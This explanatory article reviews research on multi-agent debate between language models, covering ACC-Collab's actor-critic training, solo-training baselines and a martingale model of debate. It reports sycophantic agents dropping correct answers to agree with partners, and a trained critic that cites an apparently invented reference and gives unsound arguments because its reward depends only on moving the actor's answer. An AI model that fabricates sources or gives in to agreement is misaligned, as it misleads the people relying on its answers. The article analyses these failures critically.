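# Training language models to answer alone and training them to collaborate in multi-agent debate: what each delivers

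## How multi-agent debate works and what a model can be trained for

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The participants, called agents, can be copies of one model or different models. The aim is a correct joint answer. Researchers mostly study debate on questions whose answers a program can check, such as school mathematics problems or multiple-choice exam questions.

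Most models used in debates have had no practice at debating. Their developers improved them largely through solo training, which is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that rewards or imitates correct answers given by one model without any discussion. Collaboration training instead fine-tunes a model on discussions and uses their outcomes as the training signal. In 2024, Estornell and colleagues, who built a collaboration-training method named ACC-Collab, argued that solo training does little to improve how models take part in discussion. Most experiments relevant to this claim use models of 2 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

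### The debate procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of debate that later evaluations still use as a baseline. It uses only prompts, so it requires no training and no access to a model's internals.

1. Each agent receives the question separately and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The program that runs the debate copies the other agents' responses into a new prompt for each agent and asks for an updated answer. For arithmetic, the prompt tells the agent to use the others' opinions "carefully as additional advice".
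3. The program repeats the second step for as many rounds as the budget allows.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins. This is a majority vote.

In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Du and colleagues show three agents debating the value of 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18, which is −293. In the first round the agents answered 378 (the last product, 21 × 18), −351 and −357. In the second round, after each agent had read the other two responses, they answered −293, −293 and 19, so −293 won the vote. No agent had the right answer in the first round, so none could have copied it from another. The printed example omits the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the agents reworked the problem or used sound steps from the wrong solutions.

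Du and colleagues ran the procedure with three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, over two rounds. On arithmetic, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among independent answers got 75.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they scored 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Each test had only one hundred problems, and the reported error margins on the word problems are about as wide as debate's lead over the vote. Debate also takes more computation, because three agents produce six responses over two rounds, twice as many as a three-way vote.

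The agents usually converged on one answer, but sometimes they all confidently affirmed a wrong one. Du and colleagues described the models as "agreeable", perhaps because they had been trained on human feedback. Prompting them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Measuring what discussion adds

Four measures describe a debate, and the sum above supplies most of them.

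Initial accuracy is the share of correct answers before a model has read any other model's response. In the example, it is zero out of three. Debate gain is accuracy after discussion minus accuracy before it, with answers combined the same way both times. Counted agent by agent, accuracy rose from 0% to 67%, a gain of 67 points. Counted by majority vote, the answer went from wrong to right, a gain of 100 points on this one question. Either count is valid, but comparing a single agent's accuracy before debate with the majority vote's accuracy afterward mixes the effect of debate with the effect of voting. In the arithmetic results, that comparison gives a gain of 14.8 points, of which 8.0 come from voting without any discussion.

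The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after discussion, here two out of three. The retention rate is the share of initially right answers that stay right. It is undefined here because no agent began with a right answer. Retention failed in another debate that Du and colleagues printed. The agents had to find the true size of a concert audience that was reported as 48, an overstatement of 20%. One of two agents correctly divided 48 by 1.2 and got 40; the other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. After reading the other's answer, the first agent switched to 38.4, and by the third round both had rounded to 38. Retention and correction were both zero out of one, and average accuracy fell from 50% to zero.

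When accuracy is an average over agents, the measures fit together in one line. Write $a$ for initial accuracy, $c$ for the correction rate and $r$ for the retention rate:

$$\text{accuracy after discussion} = a\,r + (1-a)\,c$$

$$\text{debate gain} = (1-a)\,c - a\,(1-r)$$

The second line, the debate gain, is the wrong answers corrected minus the right answers lost. Solo training can lower this gain even while it raises final accuracy. Suppose a model has an initial accuracy of 80%, a correction rate of 30% and a retention rate of 95%. It ends a debate at 82%, a gain of 2 points. If solo training raises its initial accuracy to 90% and changes nothing else, it ends at 88.5%, which is 6.5 points higher than before. But its debate gain falls to −1.5 points, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose.

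Correction and retention also depend on the partners. A model will correct more of its own mistakes when its partners give better answers, even if it has become no better at reading those answers.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method in this field. Developers collect examples of good responses, which can be correct solutions or whole discussions, and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more likely.

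Preference optimisation works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. Its most common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to increase

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows when the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the starting model.

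Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no examples of good responses. The model writes answers, a program compares each with the known solution, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, replaces such questions with others. It also lets a single update raise the probability of unlikely wording further than GRPO does, which helps keep the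 model's answers varied.

### Three objectives

What a model learns from any of these methods depends on where the training signal comes from. With DPO, for example, if the preferred response is a correct solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution, the model learns to solve problems alone. If the preferred response is a message after which the group reached the correct answer, and the rejected one is a message after which it did not, the model learns to help the group reach correct answers. If a judge's verdict ranks the two responses, the model learns to persuade the judge.

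A response that does well on one of these objectives can do badly on another. Solo training gives full reward for a correct number without any reasoning, but a debate partner would have nothing to check. A model can also persuade a judge by skilfully defending a wrong answer, which would only harm a group.

A separate line of research on debate aims at supervision and trains models to win. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who could not solve the problem can still tell which side has the better case. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The debaters were copies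 of Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then applied a modified form of DPO with the judge's confidence in a debater's side as the reward.

The model's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' reward did not depend on which answer was true. Training the same model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such rise.

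That is good evidence that training on debates can make debates more useful to an outsider. It does not show whether training helps models reach correct answers together, because Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend. One of the two always argued for a wrong answer, and neither could switch answers, so initial accuracy, correction and retention do not apply to their experiment. The improvement was in the accuracy of a judge who could not see the text. The exchange itself seemed to matter little, since the judge did equally well with one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply to the other. The final model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the model before DPO, and better quoted evidence may explain much of the improvement. The study also did not compare debate training with training a model simply to answer the questions.

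### How untrained models fare

Researchers began to consider training models for debate because debate between models without this training turned out to be less impressive than the early results suggested.

*Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five debate frameworks with single-model methods on nine benchmarks. These methods include chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes a majority vote. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures, in per cent, for the procedure of Du and colleagues on three of the benchmarks: MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; GSM8K; and MATH, a set of competition problems.

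| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 43.1 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 70.4 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 36.5 | 40.1 | 30.0 | 40.2 |

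Debate beat the vote on MATH with both models and lost to it everywhere else in the table. With Llama on GSM8K, it did worse than a direct answer. Prompts explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues kept each framework's original prompts, and on MMLU, asking for step-by-step reasoning added about 15 points by itself, more than debate did. But they also counted how often each method corrected a single agent's wrong answers or replaced its right ones with wrong ones. Debate frameworks generally lost more right answers than the vote did, so they were weaker at retention, as defined above. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, but mixing models sometimes did. On MMLU, two copies of Llama 3.1 70B with one GPT-4o-mini reached 88.2%, compared with 84.2% for three copies of Llama and 75.0% for three copies of GPT-4o-mini.

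Studies of small models found similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 models in debates among three agents over three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but it had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers, the same number of responses as in the debate. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out.

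*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with a control in which a model revises its own answer over several rounds without seeing a peer's. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, Ministral 3 8B scored 24.7% on its first attempt alone, 48.3% after revising in isolation, and 20.7% after debate. This was the worst result for debate in that evaluation, but it shows that reading peers' answers can lower accuracy.

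In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025, since revised) attribute the loss of right answers during discussion to the incentives that the prompts create. They class the procedure of Du and colleagues as consensus-seeking and argue that it filters out informative disagreement. Their formal argument is that discussion can improve the verdict only if the messages carry information about the true answer that the initial responses lack, and a process that keeps only what the agents agree on cannot carry more information than the full set of messages. How much information is lost in practice has to be measured.

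In one task, models looked for errors in GPT-4's responses and were scored by F2, a measure out of 100 that gives most weight to finding every error. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 74.1. After a debate that sought consensus, the pair scored 79.2, closer to their average than to the better score. In the transcripts, strong agents dropped correct judgements to agree with weaker partners. Debates in which each side tried to win did far worse, and the same pair scored only 24.9.

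Different models tend to make different mistakes, and Chen and colleagues estimate that a perfect way of combining two models would remove between 18% and 77% of the better one's errors. They wrote a collaborative protocol that prompts each debater to supply evidence the other has missed and checks quotations against the source. When they paired GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B, which is about equally good at the task, the protocol beat the better single model by 2.1 to 2.6 points over ten runs, depending on which of the two also acted as judge. When they paired GPT-4o-mini with the weaker Mistral Small, the score fell from the 81.0 that GPT-4o-mini achieved alone to 79.4. Better prompts can therefore deliver some of the possible improvement, but only a small part of it.

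Both groups suspected that the models' training was part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggested that supervised fine-tuning, or examples in the prompt, could teach models to debate. Chen and colleagues noted that developers train language models mostly on single-agent objectives and proposed rewarding a debater for the information its messages add.

### A weak and a strong form of the claim

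The claim that solo training is the wrong preparation for debate has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that solo training leaves a model's discussion skill largely unchanged, meaning that, given the same messages from the same partners, the model corrects its wrong answers and keeps its right ones at about the same rates as before training. The strong form is that solo training hardly raises a debating group's accuracy after discussion.

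The strong form does not follow from the weak one. In the invented example above, correction and retention did not change, but the model still ended the debate 6.5 points higher because it had started higher. For the strong form to hold, something would have to cancel the gain from starting higher. Solo training might push all the agents towards the same mistakes, so that they could correct each other less often, or it might make a model keep its own answers even when they are wrong.

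The two forms therefore need different evidence. If a group of solo-trained models finishes a debate clearly more accurate than a group of untrained ones, the strong form is false, but the weak form may still be true. Testing the weak form requires holding the starting answers and the partners' messages fixed and checking whether the model handles them differently after training. A shrinking debate gain supports neither form, because the gain falls whenever initial accuracy rises and the other two rates stay the same.

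## The actor and critic experiment behind the claim

*ACC-Collab*, by Estornell, Ton and colleagues, mainly describes a method for training two models as a team. They released the paper in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They make their claim about solo training when discussing their results, to explain why some competing methods did not do better. The experiment compares the new team's accuracy with that of earlier methods, so it measures the effect of solo training on discussion only indirectly.

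### How the two models work together

In Du and colleagues' debates, every agent answers the question. In ACC-Collab, one model, the actor, answers, and a second model, the critic, only comments on the actor's answers. Both start from the same open model. A discussion runs for five rounds, numbered from zero.

1. In round zero, the actor answers the question alone. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes a comment.
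2. In each later round, the actor reads the question, its own previous answer and the critic's comment, and answers again. The critic then comments on the new answer.
3. The actor's answer in the last round is the team's answer.

The debate does not use a vote. Initial accuracy is the actor's accuracy in round zero, and the debate gain is the increase in that accuracy from round zero to the last round. A better critic can increase only the debate gain, because the actor gives its first answer before reading any comments.

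### Training on steered discussions

The aim is to make the actor's last answer right as often as possible. An early message affects that answer only through everything that follows it, so Estornell and colleagues score each message by the chance that the discussion will end well from that point:

$$r(z^{(t)}, x, y) = \Pr\left[\text{the actor's final answer is } y \mid x, z^{(t)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer and $z^{(t)}$ a message that the actor or the critic wrote in round $t$. To estimate the score, the program simulates one more round several times, starting from the message, and takes the share of the actor's new answers that are correct. The simulation covers only one round, so a comment that would need two rounds to change the actor's answer earns little credit.

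A model that is weak on a dataset rarely writes messages that lead to the right answer, so finding them by sampling takes a lot of computation. The method therefore steers the discussion. At each step, a model writes its natural message, a second after being given the correct answer and prompted to support it, and a third after being given a wrong answer and prompted to support that. In their conference slides, Estornell and colleagues call these additions to the prompt hints and anti-hints.

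Write $z$ for the natural message, $z_y$ for the hinted one, $z_{!y}$ for the anti-hinted one and $\varepsilon$ for a threshold. The program then keeps a pair of messages for training under one of two conditions:

$$r(z_y) - r(z) \ge \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{prefer } z_y \text{ to } z$$

$$r(z) - r(z_{!y}) \ge \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{prefer } z \text{ to } z_{!y}$$

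If neither condition holds, it discards the example. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the actor has given a wrong answer. In simulated rounds, the actor gets the question right 2 times out of 10 after the critic's natural comment and 7 times out of 10 after the hinted comment. The difference is 0.5, so the hinted comment becomes the preferred response. If the hint had raised the count only from 2 to 3, the difference of 0.1 would be too small for the comment to be worth learning.

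A hint can help only a little when the actor is already doing well. If the natural comment leads to 9 right answers out of 10, no hinted comment can improve on it enough to clear the threshold. Such questions can still supply pairs of the other type, in which the natural comment is preferred to one that misleads the actor by arguing for a wrong answer. Training can therefore reward the critic for leaving right answers alone as well as for challenging wrong ones.

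The models then train on these pairs with DPO, the preference method described above. The training prompt omits the hint, so a model learns to write unaided what it wrote when it was shown the answer. The critic trains first, while the actor stays fixed. The actor then trains on discussions with the improved critic. Estornell and colleagues compare this to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. They call the result ACC-Collab after one pass of this training and ACC-Collab+ after two.

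Some of this is training in answering questions. The objective adds up the DPO terms for every round, starting with round zero, and the appendix includes a hinted prompt for answering without any discussion. The actor can therefore learn from pairs in which a right first answer is preferred to a wrong one, although the published pseudocode starts collecting pairs only in round one, so it is unclear how many such pairs there were. Estornell and colleagues also added a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, as supervised fine-tuning does. Even in later rounds, the preferred response usually argues for the right answer to a question from the dataset.

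### The solo-trained baselines

Estornell and colleagues compared their teams with five other methods. Two needed no training. These were the procedure of Du and colleagues, with two or four agents, and a version that gives the agents different personas. DebateTune trains a model to argue effectively. The claim concerns the remaining two, SFT and DebateGPT.

SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. DebateGPT, which Subramaniam, Torralba and Li introduced in 2024, is supervised fine-tuning on answers produced by a debate. Despite its name, it is a form of solo training that teaches the model to give better answers by itself. The debate happens while developers prepare the data, so the model gets no practice in reading a partner's message and deciding whether to change its answer.

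Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MULTIAGENT FINETUNING*, describe fine-tuning a single model on the outcomes of debates. Several agents debate each training question, the majority's final answer is treated as correct, and the model learns to imitate the responses that agree with it. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) also describes training one model on records of debates. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, from ICLR 2026, comes closer to collaboration training because it uses reinforcement learning to teach models to use the debate itself.

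The comparison covered three open models: Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 2B. The five datasets were BoolQ (about 12,000 yes-or-no questions about a passage), MMLU (about 15,000 exam questions), BBH (about 5,000 reasoning problems of mixed types), SciQ (about 13,000 science questions) and ARC (about 7,000 multiple-choice reasoning questions). Estornell and colleagues measured accuracy after five rounds of discussion for every method, including those that train models to answer alone. They do not report how many copies of an SFT or DebateGPT model took part in each discussion, or how many training examples each method used.

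### The results by model

Estornell and colleagues report accuracy for each dataset separately. The averages in this table, in per cent, are calculated from their figures with equal weight for each dataset.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained debate, four agents | 75.1 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| DebateTune | 74.2 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| SFT | 75.9 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| DebateGPT | 76.6 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
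| ACC-Collab | 79.1 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| ACC-Collab+ | 79.4 | 78.5 | 72.7 |

Before rounding, ACC-Collab is 2.6 points ahead of DebateGPT with Llama, 3.1 ahead with Mistral and 0.3 behind with Gemma.

The Mistral results are the most convincing. ACC-Collab beat DebateGPT on all five datasets, by 2.1 to 3.9 points. The second pass raised accuracy from 61.0% to 67.2% on MMLU and from 51.9% to 60.1% on BBH. With Llama, the lead depends heavily on BoolQ, where ACC-Collab scored 88.7% and DebateGPT 81.5%. Without BoolQ, the average lead falls to 1.4 points, and ACC-Collab was a point behind on MMLU.

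Gemma's reversal comes entirely from MMLU, where ACC-Collab scored 51.0%, DebateGPT 58.2% and untrained debate 57.8%. Collaboration training therefore made the smallest model clearly worse at this exam. On the other four datasets, ACC-Collab averaged 78.1% and DebateGPT 76.7%. A second pass recovered part of the loss on MMLU but lowered BBH from 51.3% to 47.5%. Estornell and colleagues recommend setting some questions aside to check whether another pass does harm.

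Solo training also usually raised accuracy after discussion. Compared with four untrained agents, DebateGPT was more accurate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and SFT in 13. Averaged over the three models, DebateGPT added 1.9 points, about half the 3.7 added by ACC-Collab, which used one pass of collaboration training. ACC-Collab+ added 4.9. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim, that solo training hardly raises a group's accuracy after discussion, unless ACC-Collab's 3.7 points also count as a small improvement.

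DebateTune performed similarly to untrained debate with all three models. Training a model to argue well apparently did little to help it reach correct answers with others.

### What the claim rests on

Estornell and colleagues observe that SFT and DebateGPT are sometimes not much better than untrained debate. They say this is mainly because these methods aim to improve a model's single response and "do little to improve their collaborative abilities". In their example, BoolQ with Llama, four untrained agents scored 81.1%, compared with 79.8% for SFT and 81.5% for DebateGPT.

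BoolQ with Llama is one of the least favourable cases for solo training in the table. On the same dataset, Mistral's accuracy rose from 79.8% in untrained debate to 84.0% with SFT and 84.8% with DebateGPT, and Gemma's rose from 75.9% to 78.3% and 81.2% respectively. Llama gained almost four points from either method on BBH. Other results were also flat, especially on ARC, where every method scored within about three points of the others with any one model.

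Even in that case, the final accuracy does not show the cause. The training may have taught Llama nothing about BoolQ, leaving its first answers no better than before, or it may have improved those answers and the discussion then made them worse again. Only the second would be a failure of collaboration. Accuracy in round zero would distinguish the two, but Estornell and colleagues report accuracy by round only as lines on a plot.

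They also measured how much accuracy rose during the discussion, as a percentage of accuracy in round zero. ACC-Collab+ improved most with all three models, while SFT and DebateGPT improved little with Llama. This measure is closer to a test of discussion skill, although dividing by initial accuracy makes the same gain look smaller for a model that starts higher. These results also appear only in a chart, averaged over the five datasets. Estornell and colleagues did not report correction or retention rates, so readers cannot tell whether a small improvement came from fixing few errors or from losing right answers.

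The plots for BoolQ contain a finding that complicates the story. ACC-Collab's actor was already more accurate than the SFT and DebateGPT models in round zero, before the critic had written anything. Estornell and colleagues point this out themselves, as a sign that their training can also produce better solo answers. But it means that some of ACC-Collab's final advantage has nothing to do with collaboration:

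$$\text{lead after discussion} = \text{lead in initial accuracy} + \text{lead in debate gain}$$

Only the last term concerns what happens during the discussion, and the published tables do not give it.

It is also odd that training for collaboration beats solo training at answering alone. This is most likely because ACC-Collab differs from SFT and DebateGPT in more than its objective. Those two methods train a model to imitate good responses. ACC-Collab also contrasts good responses with bad ones, and it uses hints to obtain good responses to questions the model would normally get wrong. Either difference could make a model better at answering questions, even if it never takes part in a discussion.

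A fairer baseline would have been an actor trained with DPO on the same number of pairs, using hinted first answers alone. If ACC-Collab still did better after discussion, its practice in discussion would explain the advantage. Without that comparison, ACC-Collab's results show that one elaborate training method beat two simpler ones, but not how much of the benefit came from collaboration. Later studies have compared the two kinds of training signal more directly.

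### Swapping the partners

Swapping partners shows more clearly what each model contributed. Estornell and colleagues paired a trained actor with an untrained critic, and a trained critic with an untrained actor. The figures are again calculated averages over the five datasets, in per cent.

| Team | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained actor, untrained critic | 78.7 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
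| Untrained actor, trained critic | 76.9 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| Both trained | 79.1 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The trained actor kept most of the team's advantage when its critic was untrained. With Llama, it stayed 2.1 points ahead of DebateGPT, compared with 2.6 for the fully trained team. With Mistral, the lead was 1.8 points, compared with 3.1. The actor may have become better at using comments or just better at answering. Swapping the critic can't show which, because the same model both answers and uses the comments.

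The paper's best evidence that training improved collaboration comes from pairing a trained critic with an untrained actor, the model that gives the answers. The actor's first answers were no better than before, so any improvement had to come through the critic's comments. This team beat four-agent untrained debate by 1.8 points with Llama, 4.1 with Mistral and 1.0 with Gemma. With Mistral, it also beat DebateGPT by 2.1 points.

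The comparison lacks its natural baseline, an untrained actor with an untrained critic. Estornell and colleagues ran such teams for another part of the study but did not report their accuracy. Four-agent debate is an imperfect substitute because its agents exchange answers and none is assigned to criticise. The division of labour could therefore have made the measured difference larger or smaller.

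A critic can also help by knowing the answer. It trained on questions from the same dataset, with hinted comments that argued for the right answer, and this may have made it better at solving the questions itself. It can then pass this knowledge to the actor by naming the right option in a comment. The paper doesn't test an SFT or DebateGPT model as the critic, which would have shown whether solo training has the same benefit in that role.

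Training the critic added little once the actor was trained. Replacing the untrained critic with a trained one raised the average by 0.5 points with Llama and 1.3 with Mistral, and lowered it by 0.2 with Gemma. The actor and critic were trained on the same questions, so the critic's feedback may have contained little that the actor had not already learned.

Most of Gemma's loss on MMLU came from training the actor. The trained actor scored 51.9% with an untrained critic, while an untrained actor scored 56.6% with the trained critic, close to the 57.8% scored when neither was trained.

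### What the critic learned to say

Estornell and colleagues saw the actor's responses become more accurate, with no notable change in style. The critic was too agreeable to be of much use before training, but afterward it disagreed more often and gave more detailed reasons.

The appendix gives nine examples in which the actor's answer is wrong. The untrained critic called the answer correct in seven and mostly correct in the other two, usually adding a supporting detail. The trained critic argued for a different answer in seven and endorsed the wrong answer in two. The conference slides add a similar case about how plants might adapt to the loss of honey bees. Estornell and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the counts do not show how often the critic disagrees in general.

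Some of the trained critic's objections are good. In one example, a friend believes that a crisis always comes up whenever a holiday is planned, and the actor labelled this psychological reactance, which is resistance to a threat to one's freedom. The critic replied that seeing a link between unrelated events is illusory correlation, and it defined both terms correctly.

In other objections, the critic argues for a better answer but gives bad reasons. One question was about an experiment by the psychologists Aronson and Mills, which found that people rated a dull group as more interesting after a severe initiation. The actor had chosen "less interesting". The trained critic argued for the right option but cited "Sue Carter & Branscombe, 1994", which appears to be invented. It also missed the explanation that made the experiment famous, that people justify the effort they have made.

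In an example about hurricanes, the critic objected to a claim about spring that does not appear in the actor's response. It then offered the date when hurricane activity peaks as evidence of when the season begins. Its other evidence was a season that started on 3 January 1938, which the actor had already used to support the wrong answer.

An example about archaeological sites gives a date for Poverty Point, in Louisiana, that is about 1,500 years too early. In a puzzle about people swapping presents, the critic said that Gertrude received a brown present and later swapped with Alice, but then concluded that Gertrude could still have the brown one.

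The trained critic endorsed two wrong answers. In one case, the actor answered "a zygote" to a question about the earliest stage of an organism. The critic agreed and offered to explain why the alternatives were wrong, but it ruled out options A and C and never mentioned B, the only other alternative. In the other case, the actor chose two options at once in a question about rocks, and the critic gave reasons for both.

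The training method makes such comments likely. A hinted prompt includes the instruction that the critic's details "must support the fact that the correct answer is" the hinted answer. Several of the trained critic's comments repeat this wording almost exactly, even without a hint. The critic has learned to argue for an answer. The scoring reinforces this because it depends on the actor's next answer, so an invented reference that moves the actor to the right option scores as well as a sound argument.

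Estornell and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess the reasoning steps in 500 discussions per dataset, all of which had ended in a correct answer. The average accuracy of the steps across datasets rose from 82.7% to 85.2% with Llama, from 81.9% to 91.1% with Mistral and from 79.9% to 83.7% with Gemma. On BBH, Mistral improved from 53.8% to 81.8%, but Llama fell from 61.0% to 57.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

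This suggests that the discussions behind right answers did not generally become less sound. But the sample leaves out every discussion that ended in a wrong answer, including any in which a false objection led the actor to abandon a right one. The nine printed examples can't show this either, because the actor starts out wrong in all of them. A critic that objected to everything would look good on these examples. Showing that this critic can tell right answers from wrong ones would require knowing how often it objects to each and how often the actor keeps its answer.

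### Why the untrained critic was agreeable

Part of the untrained critic's tendency to agree may come from its prompt. Its instructions are to help improve the correctness of a response by "briefly providing some additional details" that the response may have missed, not to check whether the answer is right. A critic that adds a supporting detail to a wrong answer is following these instructions fairly literally. Testing the untrained critic with a prompt to check the answer first would have been an easy way to find out how much of the change required training.

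A better prompt might not have been enough, however. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a prompt that offered agents a payoff for correctness, intended to make them prioritize being correct over agreeing. The idea came from political science, where survey respondents give less partisan answers to factual questions when paid for correct ones. The agents switched from right answers to wrong ones at least as often as with the ordinary prompt. Du and colleagues, by contrast, had some success with prompts that made agents more stubborn, so the effect seems to depend on the prompt and the model.

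Later work found the same weakness outside the actor and critic format. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) identifies sycophancy, or excessive agreement, as a central cause of failure in debates. Agents gave up their disagreements before reaching a correct conclusion, and the debates were less accurate than single agents. *The Cost of Consensus* attributes sycophancy largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between responses. This training rewards a helpful tone and discourages confrontation.

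If that is the cause, it plausibly explains the claim about solo training. More practice solving problems gives a model no reason to challenge a partner, so the model could keep its habit of agreeing. Estornell and colleagues compared an untrained critic with one trained by their own method. They did not test this explanation directly, and their paper has no examples of comments by a solo-trained critic.

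More disagreement would not help every model equally, because a model also has to judge which objections to accept. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* reports how often pairs of untrained models changed their answers on 1,172 questions from the harder part of ARC. Two copies of the very small Qwen 2.5 0.5B made 265 changes from wrong to right and 253 from right to wrong, so the changes almost cancelled out. With the 1.5B version, the counts were 249 and 115, so the larger model was still easily swayed, but more often from wrong to right.

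Estornell and colleagues trained and tested each ACC-Collab team on different questions from the same dataset, and they acknowledge that performance in other domains is unknown. The critic may have learned how to examine an answer, or it may have learned which answers tend to be right in BoolQ or SciQ. Having a critic trained on science questions comment on BBH's reasoning problems would help distinguish these possibilities. The researchers also note that they mainly used questions with a clear correct answer, and caution that their results may not carry over to models larger than 8 billion parameters.

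## Why a better solver is not automatically a better debater

A group can finish a debate with a better answer because its members began with better answers, because a vote outweighed their scattered mistakes, or because they learned something from one another. Accuracy after discussion, the main measure in the ACC-Collab experiment, combines all three effects. A mathematical model of debate separates them and shows how solo training can help a group without improving its discussions.

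### Debate as counting answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe each agent by a list of weights, one for every possible answer. If the weights are $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(K)}$ and answer 1 is right, the agent gives the right answer with probability

$$p = \frac{\alpha^{(1)}}{\alpha^{(1)} + \dots + \alpha^{(K)}}$$

Here $p$, called the agent's belief in the right answer, is only the probability that the agent gives that answer. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. This works like repeatedly drawing coloured balls from an urn and adding more balls of the colours just drawn.

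Suppose five identical agents each put a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers will be right, and each agent's belief becomes (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 60%. If four answers happen to be right, belief rises to 66.7%, and if only two are, it falls to 53.3%. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, it does not move:

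$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_t \mid \text{weights after round } t-1\right] = p_{t-1}$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that the property holds whenever an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition, called mean consistency. In such a debate, agents on average change as many wrong answers to right ones as right answers to wrong ones, so the debate gain counted agent by agent is zero.

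The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that agents count answers and never examine arguments. A peer with a careful proof therefore influences an agent exactly as much as a peer with a lucky guess.

### What the vote adds

If reading peers' responses adds nothing on average, any improvement has to come from the vote. When there are two possible answers, the majority of five independent agents is right 68.3% of the time if each agent is right 60% of the time, and 83.7% of the time if each is right 70% of the time. Solo training that raised every agent from 60% to 70% would therefore raise the group's accuracy by 15.4 points, even if the agents had learned nothing about discussion. The weak form of the claim about solo training can therefore be true even if the strong form is false.

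Voting amplifies the most common answer, so it can also lower accuracy. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and there is one wrong alternative, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. When wrong answers are scattered over many options, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group of independent voters will almost certainly choose the right answer if it is the most likely answer.

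Voting after a discussion can even be slightly less accurate than voting before it. In the urn example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round of counting is right 67.5% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all five have added the same balls to their urns, so they now tend to be wrong at the same time.

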